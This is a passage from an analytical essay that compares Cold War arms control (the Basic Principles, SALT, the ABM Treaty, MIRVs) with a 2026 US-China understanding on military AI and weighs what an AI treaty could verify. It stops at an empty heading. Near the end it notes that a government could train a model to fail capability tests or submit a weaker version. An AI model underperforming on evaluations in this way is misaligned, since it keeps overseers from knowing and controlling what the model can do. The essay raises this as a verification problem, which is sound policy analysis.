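American Foreign Relations concludes that the Basic Principles "papered over" the rivalry's central conflicts and were bound to disappoint. The October war supports this. Soviet leaders had kept quiet about an ally's war plans, as governments often do, but the pledge made their silence look like a broken promise. American critics later said Soviet conduct in Angola and Afghanistan broke the pledge too. Moscow also had reason to feel cheated. After the war, Kissinger negotiated Israeli withdrawals largely without the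 Soviet Union, and Egypt moved to the American side, which was perhaps the clearest unilateral advantage either power gained that decade.

Kissinger defended the principles in his memoirs as a standard for judging Soviet behaviour and resisting violations, rather than a contract. The American letter of October 1973 used them this way. Negotiators could also quote them. The June 1973 guidelines for the next round of SALT, published by the United Nations, repeat the sentence on unilateral advantage and refer to "equal security interests". A Soviet negotiator could cite that wording whenever the Americans tried to keep a lead.

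On balance, the pledges seem to have been a disappointment. They gave each side language for its complaints, but there is little sign that such complaints changed anyone's conduct. The naval complaint of 1983 worked because it concerned a specific act, obstructing a search, which an admiral could order his ships to stop. A complaint about "unilateral advantage" was harder to act on, because meeting it would have required a government to change its foreign policy.

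The same sentence would cause trouble almost at once between the United States and China. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The two countries were also still arguing over Chinese supplies of rare earths. Either could call the other's policy an effort to gain unilateral advantage. Bessent avoided this problem by insisting that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition.

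### The 2024 nuclear statement

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is much narrower than the Basic Principles and easy to keep, because no leader wants to hand that decision to a machine. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites it as a sign that even these rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war. He also notes that the United States, China, Britain and France have said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions.

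The statement covers the decision itself, but not the information a leader bases it on. An AI system could report an incoming attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to act could approve the recommendation. A human would formally have made the decision. Horowitz points out that developers would have to train such a warning system on simulated data, because there are hardly any real nuclear attacks to learn from.

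The 2024 wording might exclude so little that a Soviet system called Perimeter would have satisfied it. Historians disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it passed the authority to launch to local commanders. People would still have fired the missiles, even though a machine decided who could give the order.

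Horowitz argues that governments will be less tempted to automate when they are confident that their nuclear forces could survive a first strike and hit back. If he is right, the pledge will come under the most strain when one side fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack, which is also when it is most needed.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

The November 2026 understanding is broader than the nuclear statement and much less clear. Bessent described it on American television the day after the leaders met, and AsiaOne quotes him giving versions that don't quite match. In one, he said "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover even a small drone choosing its route. He then said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human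 being involved". That version covers only the start of an operation, so a general could order an offensive and leave AI to choose every target in it.

China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military action. It says the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, but it presents the statement on AI as Xi's own view and records no reply from Trump on AI.

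Bessent's account leaves out civilian AI, which the Chinese wording covers, and describes humans as "involved", which is weaker than "control". The Chinese account leaves out the agreement itself. Trump gave a third version. According to BigGo Finance, he told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails but had not gone into what "minimum" meant.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". It was an obvious place for a shared sentence on AI, but it doesn't mention AI or repeat the 2024 statement on human control. The leaders promise talks on reducing nuclear risks, but Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) point out in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*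 that the declaration includes no time frame and no commitment to cut arsenals.

Despite their faults, the Basic Principles gave both sides a common text. The American and Soviet ambassadors to the UN, George Bush and Yakov Malik, jointly asked the Security Council to circulate them (Malik and Bush (1972), in *Letter dated 2 June 1972 from the Permanent Representatives*). By contrast, an American diplomat who accused China of breaking the Shenzhen understanding would have to quote Bessent, and a Chinese diplomat could reply that Beijing had made no such promise.

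Some of the old ambiguity has also returned. At the three-way summit, Xi again called for "peaceful coexistence" between major countries, according to Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026). He also describes the whole relationship with Washington as one of "strategic stability". Horowitz uses that term, as American specialists usually do, for a situation where neither side feels pressure to strike first. Xi's version includes trade and mutual respect, and perhaps Taiwan, so an agreement to preserve "strategic stability" could easily mean different things in Washington and Beijing.

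### What would count as "major" and "involved"?

A troop threshold like the one in the Helsinki Final Act would not work for AI. A cyberattack that shuts down a city's electricity needs no troops, and a thousand small drone strikes may add up to a campaign even if each falls below any threshold. A small action can also have major consequences, as when an uncrewed boat fires on a warship in disputed waters. A list of targets and weapons would probably work better than a threshold based on size.

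"Involved" is harder still, because some decisions leave no time for thought. A ship's radar may not detect a fast missile flying just above the waves until it is 30 kilometres away. At 850 metres a second, the missile arrives about 35 seconds later, so navies use defensive guns that can fire automatically. An officer is involved earlier, when he switches the gun on and sets what it may shoot at. This arrangement is reasonable for shooting down missiles but dangerous for attacking a port.

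Having a person approve each attack does not solve the problem either. If software proposes 400 targets in an eight-hour shift, the approving officer has 72 seconds for each. Horowitz warns of "automation bias", the tendency to stop looking for errors in a machine one trusts. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported it as a malfunction. An officer who trusted the system more might have passed the warning on, even though a human would still have been "involved" in the decision.

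An outsider could observe very little of how a strike was decided. A strike that a general planned looks the same from abroad as one that software planned and a general approved. A very fast response is some evidence that software made the decision, since nobody can consider one in a tenth of a second. But a slower response doesn't show that a person made it, because a programmer can make an automatic system wait a minute before it acts.

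Even the term "AI" leaves room to evade a pledge. Horowitz describes how people tend to stop calling a system AI once it works and becomes routine. A ministry could therefore exempt an old targeting program by calling it ordinary software.

### Wording that someone could test

More exact wording would give both countries something specific to ask about, though it would not let either see inside the other's command posts. The table shows how the Shenzhen understanding might be rewritten.

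| Present wording | More testable wording | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| "Major" action | A published list, such as long-range missile launches, firing on crewed ships or aircraft, and cyberattacks on nuclear command or power systems | Whether an attack it suffered is on the list |
| A human is "involved" | An officer approves the specific target and a period for the attack before it begins | The record of approval, if the other side produces it |
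| No exception for defence | Software may fire by itself only at incoming missiles, shells and drones | What the weapon hit |
| "SI" or "AI" | Any software that chooses a target or starts an attack | Nothing directly, but the excuse about ordinary software disappears |
| No procedure for complaints | A written answer within 72 hours | Whether the answer arrived |

The second row depends on records that a government could forge after an incident. An adapted version of the sealed mark suggested earlier for AI agents could prevent some of these forgeries. Every hour, each military would compute a single code from its log of approvals and send it to the other. In a dispute, one side could disclose a log entry, and the other could use the code to check that the entry had existed when the code was sent. This would stop a government from inventing an approval days later, but it could not show that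 the officer had thought about what he was approving.

The wording would also have to deal with accidents. If an autonomous American boat sinks a Chinese patrol vessel without orders, Washington will want to say that no human approved the attack, because that is the best evidence that it was not an act of war. Under a strict pledge, saying so would mean admitting that the United States had broken its promise. A better text would extend the 1971 reporting duty to unapproved attacks and treat concealing one as a more serious breach than the attack itself.

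## What did SALT limit, and what did it miss?

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the exact, checkable rules that the Basic Principles lacked. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the two SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. One was a treaty that limited missile defences, and the other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of offensive missile launchers. Both governments largely kept to these limits. But neither agreement limited warheads, and by the start of 1980 each country had about 3,500 more than in 1972.

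### Why give up defences?

It may seem odd for two governments to promise to leave most of their people undefended. When McNamara urged Kosygin to forgo missile defences in 1967, according to the historian Hal Brands in ChinaTalk's summary, Kosygin replied angrily that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral!"

The Americans argued, and Moscow came to accept, that defences lead the other side to build more missiles. Suppose a country relies on 1,000 warheads to deter an attack, and its rival builds 500 interceptors that can each stop one. The first country now needs 1,500 warheads to do the same damage, and the rival then has a reason to build more interceptors. Defences also help an attacker more than a victim. Interceptors that could not stop 1,000 warheads might stop the 100 that survived a surprise attack, so a country building them can look as if it is preparing to strike first.

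The Soviet Union started building a missile defence around Moscow in the mid-1960s. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a study based on American archives, shows that Washington justified putting several warheads on each missile largely as a way to overwhelm such defences.

The preamble of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, printed in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), gives the same reasoning. The treaty allowed each country to defend two areas, its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Most of the other articles closed loopholes. They banned interceptors at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, and launchers that could reload rapidly. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outward, because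 a large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors.

A 1974 protocol to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty reduced the areas each country could defend from two to one. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota, but shut the site down in 1976, months after completing it. The treaty had no end date, but either side could leave with six months' notice. The United States left in June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

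### The freeze on launchers

The Interim Agreement was to last five years while the two governments negotiated something more complete. It barred both sides from starting to build fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972 (Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement*, 1972). The text gives no totals for these launchers, so the figures in the first row below come from Kieninger, while the submarine figures come from the agreement's protocol.

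| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers | 1,054 | 1,607 |
| Submarine launchers, including those under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |
| Heavy bombers | No limit | No limit |

The United States could go above 656 submarine launchers, and the Soviet Union above 740, only by retiring an older launcher for each new one. To reach 950, the Soviet Union therefore had to dismantle 210 old launchers.

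Washington accepted the smaller numbers partly because it had stopped adding land-based launchers in the late 1960s, while the Soviet Union was still building, so a freeze did not stop anything the United States planned to do. The permitted American missiles also carried more warheads, about 5,900 to the Soviet Union's roughly 3,700, according to a June 1972 letter from Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California. The agreement also left out heavy bombers, of which the United States had more than three times as many. Kieninger reports that Kissinger told senators the agreement confined the competition to technology, where he thought the United States had a significant advantage.

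Soviet negotiators did not think the numbers favoured them. Vladimir Semenov, their chief delegate, argued that the extra Soviet submarines only partly made up for American submarine bases abroad and NATO allies' submarines. His American counterpart, Gerard Smith, rejected this argument twice, the second time on the day of the signing.

### Counting silos instead of missiles

The negotiators chose to limit launchers because satellites could see them. To build a silo, crews dig a hole tens of metres deep, line it with concrete and surround it with roads and fences, which takes many months. Missile submarines come out of a few known shipyards and have a row of hatches along the deck. But a missile can sit in an ordinary shed, and a warhead is small enough to move in a lorry. In 1972 the number of launchers was also a fair guide to the threat from Soviet missiles, because each missile could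 attack only one target.

Satellites couldn't see everything about a silo, and the Americans worried that the Soviet Union would put much bigger missiles into its existing silos. The agreement banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation refused to define "heavy". The Americans therefore stated unilaterally that they would treat any missile significantly larger than the largest existing light one as heavy. The two sides did agree that modernisation could increase a silo's dimensions by no more than 10 to 15 per cent, but a silo that is 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper has 52 per cent more room inside.

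From about 1975 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-19, a much larger missile than the SS-11 it replaced. The SS-19 counted as heavy under the American statement of 1972, but Moscow had never accepted that statement, just as Beijing has not endorsed Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding. SALT II later defined a heavy missile as one larger than the SS-19, which it named as the largest light missile in service. It also limited the increase in a silo's volume to 32 per cent, the amount produced by a 15 per cent increase in diameter alone.

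### Satellites and a commission

Both SALT I agreements relied on "national technical means" of verification, a phrase that covered a country's own satellites, radars and listening posts without naming them. The agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's systems or deliberately hiding what those systems were meant to see. They did not require either side to change its existing building practices, so a shipyard that already fitted out submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

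In 1972 the Soviet Union promised to leave American satellites alone, which gave spy satellites a kind of legal protection. Twelve years earlier it had shot down an American U-2 spy plane and put its pilot on trial. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that some arms treaties were checked by such surveillance alone, while later ones added declarations of each side's weapons and on-site inspections.

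The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty created the Standing Consultative Commission, where American and Soviet officials met in private to handle disputes. They could raise doubts about compliance, volunteer information, agree on how to dismantle old weapons and propose amendments. The pledges of 1972 and 1973 had no comparable forum for complaints.

The commission worked well on small problems. Moscow objected to the shelters that American crews put over missile silos during construction, and SALT II later banned shelters that impeded verification. In 1976 Soviet officials admitted to the commission that they had fallen behind in dismantling old launchers, and agreed on a new date. According to an official American account reprinted by Russian Life (2008), in every case Washington raised under SALT I, the Soviet activity stopped or further information settled the matter.

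The Standing Consultative Commission was less successful in the 1980s. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, far from any border. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space. The United States had found the radar without inspectors, but the commission could not resolve the dispute. The Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the ABM Treaty only in October 1989, after Soviet policy towards the West had changed.

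### Several warheads on one missile

The most important omission was the MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads on a small manoeuvring platform. After the main engines burn out, the platform turns and adjusts its speed to release the warheads one at a time towards different targets. Such a missile still counted as one launcher under the Interim Agreement.

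The United States replaced 550 of its single-warhead land-based missiles with the Minuteman III, which carried three. It still had 1,054 land-based launchers, but the number of warheads on them rose from 1,054 to 2,154 (504 missiles with one each, plus 550 with three). It also equipped 496 submarine launchers with missiles it had tested with up to fourteen warheads.

The Soviet Union did the same with larger missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses Soviet archives to reconstruct the country's land-based missile force year by year. In 1972 the force had 1,293 modern launchers, all for missiles that could attack only one target each. The table shows the force in 1978.

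| Soviet land-based missiles, 1978 | Launchers | Separate targets per missile | Total targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 with eight warheads | 136 | 8 | 1,088 |
| SS-18 with ten warheads | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| SS-19 | 170 | 6 | 1,020 |
| SS-17 | 110 | 4 | 440 |
| All others in service | 930 | 1 | 930 |
| Silos under reconstruction | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,416 | | 3,578 |

The number of modern launchers had grown by about 10 per cent, as crews finished silos already under construction, but the number of targets those launchers could attack had nearly tripled.

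The US Defense Department estimated that, including bombers, the total American arsenal grew from 5,700 warheads in mid-1972 to 9,200 in January 1980, and the Soviet arsenal from 2,500 to 6,000. Norris and Cochran (1997), in *US–USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces*, think the real totals were higher on both sides, partly because the Pentagon published low figures to protect its sources and war plans.

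MIRVs also made a surprise attack look more attractive. When each missile has one warhead, an attacker who aims two warheads at every silo uses two missiles to destroy one. A missile with ten warheads can attack five silos, and if each silo holds a Minuteman III with three warheads, the attacker may destroy fifteen warheads with one missile. By the late 1970s many American analysts believed that 210 Soviet missiles with ten warheads each, enough to aim almost two at each of the 1,054 American silos, could destroy about 90 per cent of the American land-based force.

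This calculation, which critics of détente called the "window of vulnerability", depended on accuracy as well as numbers. American intelligence estimated that half the warheads from the improved Soviet missiles would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. Podvig found Soviet test records showing a figure of about 400 metres. On those figures, the Soviet Union's ability to destroy silos in 1991 barely matched what American intelligence had estimated a decade earlier. American submarines and bombers could also have struck back even if the silos were destroyed. Analysts had counted the launchers correctly from satellite images, but their estimates of how well the missiles worked differed widely.

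### Why nobody banned MIRVs

American officials recognised in time that limiting only some weapons was a problem. In 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed that both countries "stop where we are" by banning missile defences and multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) together. He told Nixon's advisers that leaving some weapons uncontrolled would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

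A ban on multiple-warhead missiles would have been easy to verify only if it came before either side had tested them enough to trust them. Satellites and radars could detect a missile releasing several warheads during a test flight. Once the missile was in its silo, outsiders could not count its warheads without an inspection, which Moscow would not allow.

The United States had begun testing MIRVs in August 1968. By June 1969 it had flown seven land-based missiles with them and planned 21 more flights over the next year, while the Soviet Union had not started testing. Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep this lead, which they saw as a replacement for the numerical superiority the United States had lost. Nixon did not allow Smith to put his proposal to the Soviet delegation.

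But Congress was pressing for restraint, and in April 1970 Washington proposed a ban. Kieninger shows that the White House designed it to fail. It covered testing and deployment but not production, and it required inspections on Soviet soil. The Soviet counterproposal banned production and deployment but not testing, and included no inspections. The American terms would have let the United States keep making a weapon it had already tested, while the Soviet terms would have given Soviet engineers time to run the tests they had missed.

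Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want to rely on intelligence alone, which was reasonable because a hidden violation would have been serious. But the demand for inspections served another purpose, because Kissinger expected it to guarantee a Soviet refusal. By the summer of 1970 the Americans had finished their main tests, and according to Podvig's records the three Soviet missiles that would carry MIRVs were all in development.

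No one knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's offer in 1969. The Soviet Union was behind, so it had good reasons to accept, but its leaders might have refused to give up a technology that the Americans had already begun testing. The 1972 treaty removed the main justification for MIRVs by keeping missile defences very small, but the United States continued to deploy MIRVs.

Kissinger changed his mind within a year. In March 1973 he told the new head of the American delegation that even equal numbers of MIRVs would make it "a first strike world again". In May he asked Brezhnev not to test MIRVs on Soviet land-based missiles, while the United States kept its own. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs that summer and put the first of the missiles into service in 1974.

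### SALT II

At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed on equal ceilings for strategic arms, and Brezhnev dropped his demand for compensation for American nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe. Negotiators then spent more than four years on the details, including how to treat cruise missiles and the Soviet Backfire bomber. Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* lists the ceilings and each side's declared forces.

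| Category | Ceiling for each side | United States, June 1979 | Soviet Union, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 by the end of 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| MIRV launchers plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| MIRV launchers on land and at sea | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| MIRV launchers on land | 820 | 550 | 608 |

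To meet the limit of 2,250 launchers and bombers, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 and the United States 33. Both countries were already below the MIRV ceilings, and the Soviet Union could still add 212 land-based MIRV launchers.

The treaty also barred each side from putting more warheads on any type of missile than it had tested on that type by May 1979. This limited the SS-18 to ten warheads, though it was powerful enough to carry many more. Each side could introduce only one new type of land-based missile, defined as one that differed from existing types by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or payload, or that used a different fuel or number of stages.

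Negotiators dealt with the hidden warheads through counting rules. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, whatever it carried. The same rule applied to launchers. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, in Ukraine, silos for missiles with MIRVs looked much like silos for missiles without them, so the treaty counted every launcher in both areas as a launcher for missiles with MIRVs.

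These rules overstated the Soviet force by design. By accepting an inflated count, Moscow avoided having inspectors look under its missiles' nose cones. Podvig's figures for 1978 show 426 land-based missiles that carried MIRVs. Adding the 30 SS-18s that carried one very large warhead and 120 UR-100U missiles, which were probably the ones in the look-alike silos, gives 576, the same number the Soviet Union declared for November 1978.

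The rules depended on each side observing the other's missile tests, which led to a quarrel over radio signals. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration and fuel use to its engineers. The United States picked up these signals at listening posts and used them to work out a missile's size and how it released its warheads. The Soviet Union had begun to encrypt some of the signals. In early 1979 the United States also lost its best posts for listening to Soviet launches because of the revolution in Iran.

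SALT II let each side encrypt missile test data except where this impeded verification of the treaty. But the United States could not complain about missing data without revealing which signals it needed and how well it could intercept them. The Soviet Union continued to encrypt heavily, and in 1984 the Reagan administration accused it of breaking the rule.

SALT II faced strong opposition in the Senate, and after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked senators to postpone their vote. Neither country ratified the treaty, but both observed its terms until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In November of that year, the United States deliberately exceeded the treaty's limit of 1,320 by equipping another bomber with cruise missiles.

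The Soviet Union complied more closely than one might expect with a treaty that was not legally in force. By Podvig's figures, it had 818 land-based MIRV launchers in 1985 under the counting rules, two below the ceiling. Its total of land-based launchers stayed at almost exactly 1,398 throughout the 1980s.

### Did SALT slow the race or redirect it?

SALT had mixed results for strategic stability, which Americans understood as neither side being tempted to strike first. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty helped because neither country built a nationwide missile defence, so both could be sure that their missiles would get through. But SALT I allowed MIRVs, multiple warheads on one missile that could each hit a different target, and these made striking first more tempting.

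The effect of the limits on launchers is harder to judge. Some American analysts in the 1970s projected that the Soviet Union would have 14,000 warheads on land-based missiles by the mid-1980s. Podvig's figures imply about 6,100 in 1985. The ceilings on launchers and on warheads per missile probably account for part of the difference, though the projections may have been too high. The 1972 freeze may also have done little to constrain Soviet land-based missiles. The Soviet Union had 1,254 modern land-based launchers in 1970 and only 1,293 in 1972, which suggests that it had already built most of what it wanted.

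*Competitive Arms Control* (Maurer 2022) argues that a central purpose of the talks, for Nixon, Kissinger and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird, was to channel the competition into areas where the United States was ahead. The record on MIRVs supports this argument. Washington accepted fewer launchers, kept the technology it led in, and made sure that its own proposal to ban MIRVs would fail. On this reading, Nixon signed SALT I partly because it did not limit MIRVs.

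A biography of Paul Nitze, the Pentagon's representative at the talks, suggests that the White House was less strategic than this. Its chapter *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975* says that the details of an agreement did not matter to Nixon and Kissinger, who wanted one in time for the 1972 election. That fits Nixon's boredom with the subject, but he and Kissinger did take trouble over MIRVs, which seem to have been one of the very few details they cared about.

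Steering the competition also worked less well than they hoped. The American lead in land-based MIRVs lasted only a few years, after which the larger Soviet missiles could carry more warheads than the American ones. Kieninger calls the policy self-defeating for this reason. Brands takes a longer view in ChinaTalk, saying that by the 1980s, with the number of nuclear weapons under treaty limits, American advances in stealth aircraft, sensors and precise conventional weapons counted for more. Few of those weapons existed when Nixon signed SALT I, so this advantage looks more like the result of a stronger technological base than of a plan.

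The two readings are compatible. SALT prevented a race in missile defences and ended the growth in launchers, so both governments put more effort into what they could still improve. A cap on computing power might similarly push AI developers towards more efficient training. The result of SALT was no surprise. In 1969 Smith's agency predicted that the Soviet Union could fit its largest missiles with eight warheads each by 1978, and the first Soviet missiles with eight warheads entered service in 1974.

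## Is there anything in AI that a treaty could count?

SALT could limit launchers because they were visible and, in 1972, a fair guide to a country's nuclear strength. AI has no obvious equivalent. A model's abilities are stored in its parameters, and a trillion parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone. The owner can copy the file, hide it or replace it with a better one, and none of this would show up in satellite photographs.

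Training an AI model takes chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders can count. The objection to basing a treaty on them is that they are only loosely related to what a model can do, and that the relationship keeps changing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts this with nuclear verification, which relies on physical measurements. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. Nobody has a comparable instrument that can show whether an AI model is dangerous.

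A good unit for a treaty would be visible to the other side, rise and fall with military power, and be hard to evade.

### Chips

Chips are probably the best candidate, because so few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of eight proposals for AI agreements, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier AI chips today. A registry could track each new chip from the factory to a data centre.

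The chips already in use are harder to trace. The research institute Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace much of the rest, but they think roughly a million could remain unaccounted for. The longer governments wait, the more untracked chips there will be, much as a ban on MIRVs was easy to verify only before they were tested. Unlike MIRVs, chips become outdated within several years, so a registry of new production would gradually solve part of the problem.

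The number of chips tracks military power only roughly. A missile silo has no civilian use, but the same chip can run a bank's customer service software and search a foreign network for weaknesses, so a limit low enough to constrain an army would also constrain the economy. Chips also differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into "H100-equivalents", after a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. A treaty without this conversion would encourage countries to build faster chips, just as SALT I encouraged them to put more warheads on each missile.

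The simplest way around a national limit is to rent chips in another country. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips and servers in November 2026. The rules are aimed at Chinese use of overseas data centres, according to Tang's *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (2026). A treaty would therefore have to count chips by who uses them as well as by where they are. It would also need China to open its own chip factories to some form of monitoring, because TSMC's records would not cover them.

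### Data centres

A building with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and gives off so much heat that it needs cooling towers or large chillers, which make it conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that such a building might cover only 2,000 square metres, and only about 3 per cent of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

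Smaller data centres look like ordinary buildings. A data centre with 1,000 H100 chips can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records could help identify these sites, because computers draw steady power day and night while most offices don't. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the inspecting side would need the local utility to cooperate.

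These figures assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not rule out a secret cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although one near 100,000 would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure comes from a single open analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

Inspectors could count every data centre and still learn little about how each one is used. Converting a silo for a larger missile took months of visible work, but an operator can switch a data centre from serving customers to training a model with a few commands. Newer training methods that need less communication between chips also let a developer spread one training run across several small sites.

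### Operations used in training

Most draft treaties that set a numerical limit express it in arithmetic operations. The total for a training run measures the computation used, and a larger total has usually meant a stronger model. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set a ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) to 10²⁷, a thousand times as many. This spread suggests there is little agreement about the level at which training becomes dangerous.

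Nobody outside a data centre can see operations, so inspectors would have to calculate them from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run. If each H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. A ceiling of 10²⁵ operations would therefore apply to runs that fit in buildings too small for satellites to identify reliably.

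A developer can also get a stronger model without a larger training run. It can train an existing model further, train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a finished model work longer on each problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, sets the lowest ceiling and tries to restrict further training with a separate ceiling of 10²³ operations. It uses "superintelligence" in the older sense of AI far beyond human ability.

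The larger problem is that algorithms improve. Suppose Washington and Beijing agree on a ceiling of 10²⁵ operations per run for five years, the term of SALT I's Interim Agreement, and both obey it. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the operations needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Progress may be faster now that AI models do a growing share of the research, but the table uses the 2024 figure.

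| Years after signing | Operations at signing that would match a run at the ceiling | Lower ceiling needed to hold capability constant | H100s that could reach the lower ceiling in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 2,900 |
| 1 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 1,000 |
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 360 |
| 3 | 2.3 × 10²⁶ | 4.4 × 10²³ | 130 |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 5.5 × 10²² | 16 |

By the fifth year, a developer could obey the treaty and still train a model that would have needed 180 times as many operations when the two governments signed. MIRVs weakened SALT I's launcher limits in a similar way, nearly tripling the number of targets that Soviet land-based missiles could attack, but that took six years, while the ceiling in this example weakens by about as much in one.

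MIRVs were also easier to detect, because the other side could watch their test flights, whereas a developer can test a better algorithm indoors. Negotiators could adapt SALT II's worst-case counting rules by assuming that every training run uses the best known methods and lowering the compute ceiling each year. But developers keep their best methods secret, so neither government would know how far to lower it. Within five years, inspectors would also have to look for clusters as small as 16 chips, which fit in two servers.

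### Measured capabilities

A treaty could, in principle, limit what a model can do, regardless of how it was built. The best-known general measure of this is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's tasks are mostly in software. The treaty could ban models with a horizon above some number of hours.

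METR's time horizon is too imprecise to serve as a treaty limit. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A model that tests at eight hours might therefore have a true horizon of three and a half hours or eighteen. The same multiple can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. If a treaty allowed each side one tenfold improvement, a country that started at 30 minutes could therefore make a much larger real advance than one that started at 3.

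Tests can also overstate what models do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The internal work is much messier than the test tasks, so the comparison doesn't show that the tests are wrong, but negotiators would have to choose between very different numbers for similar models.

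Cheating would be easy as well. A government could submit a weaker version of its model or train the real one to fail the test. The two governments would have to agree on the questions in advance, and a developer who knew them could prepare a model to give whatever result the developer wanted. The test also comes only after training, when the dangerous model file already exists. Capability tests are useful for deciding whether to release a model but a poor basis for a treaty limit that a rival is trying to evade.

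### Running agents

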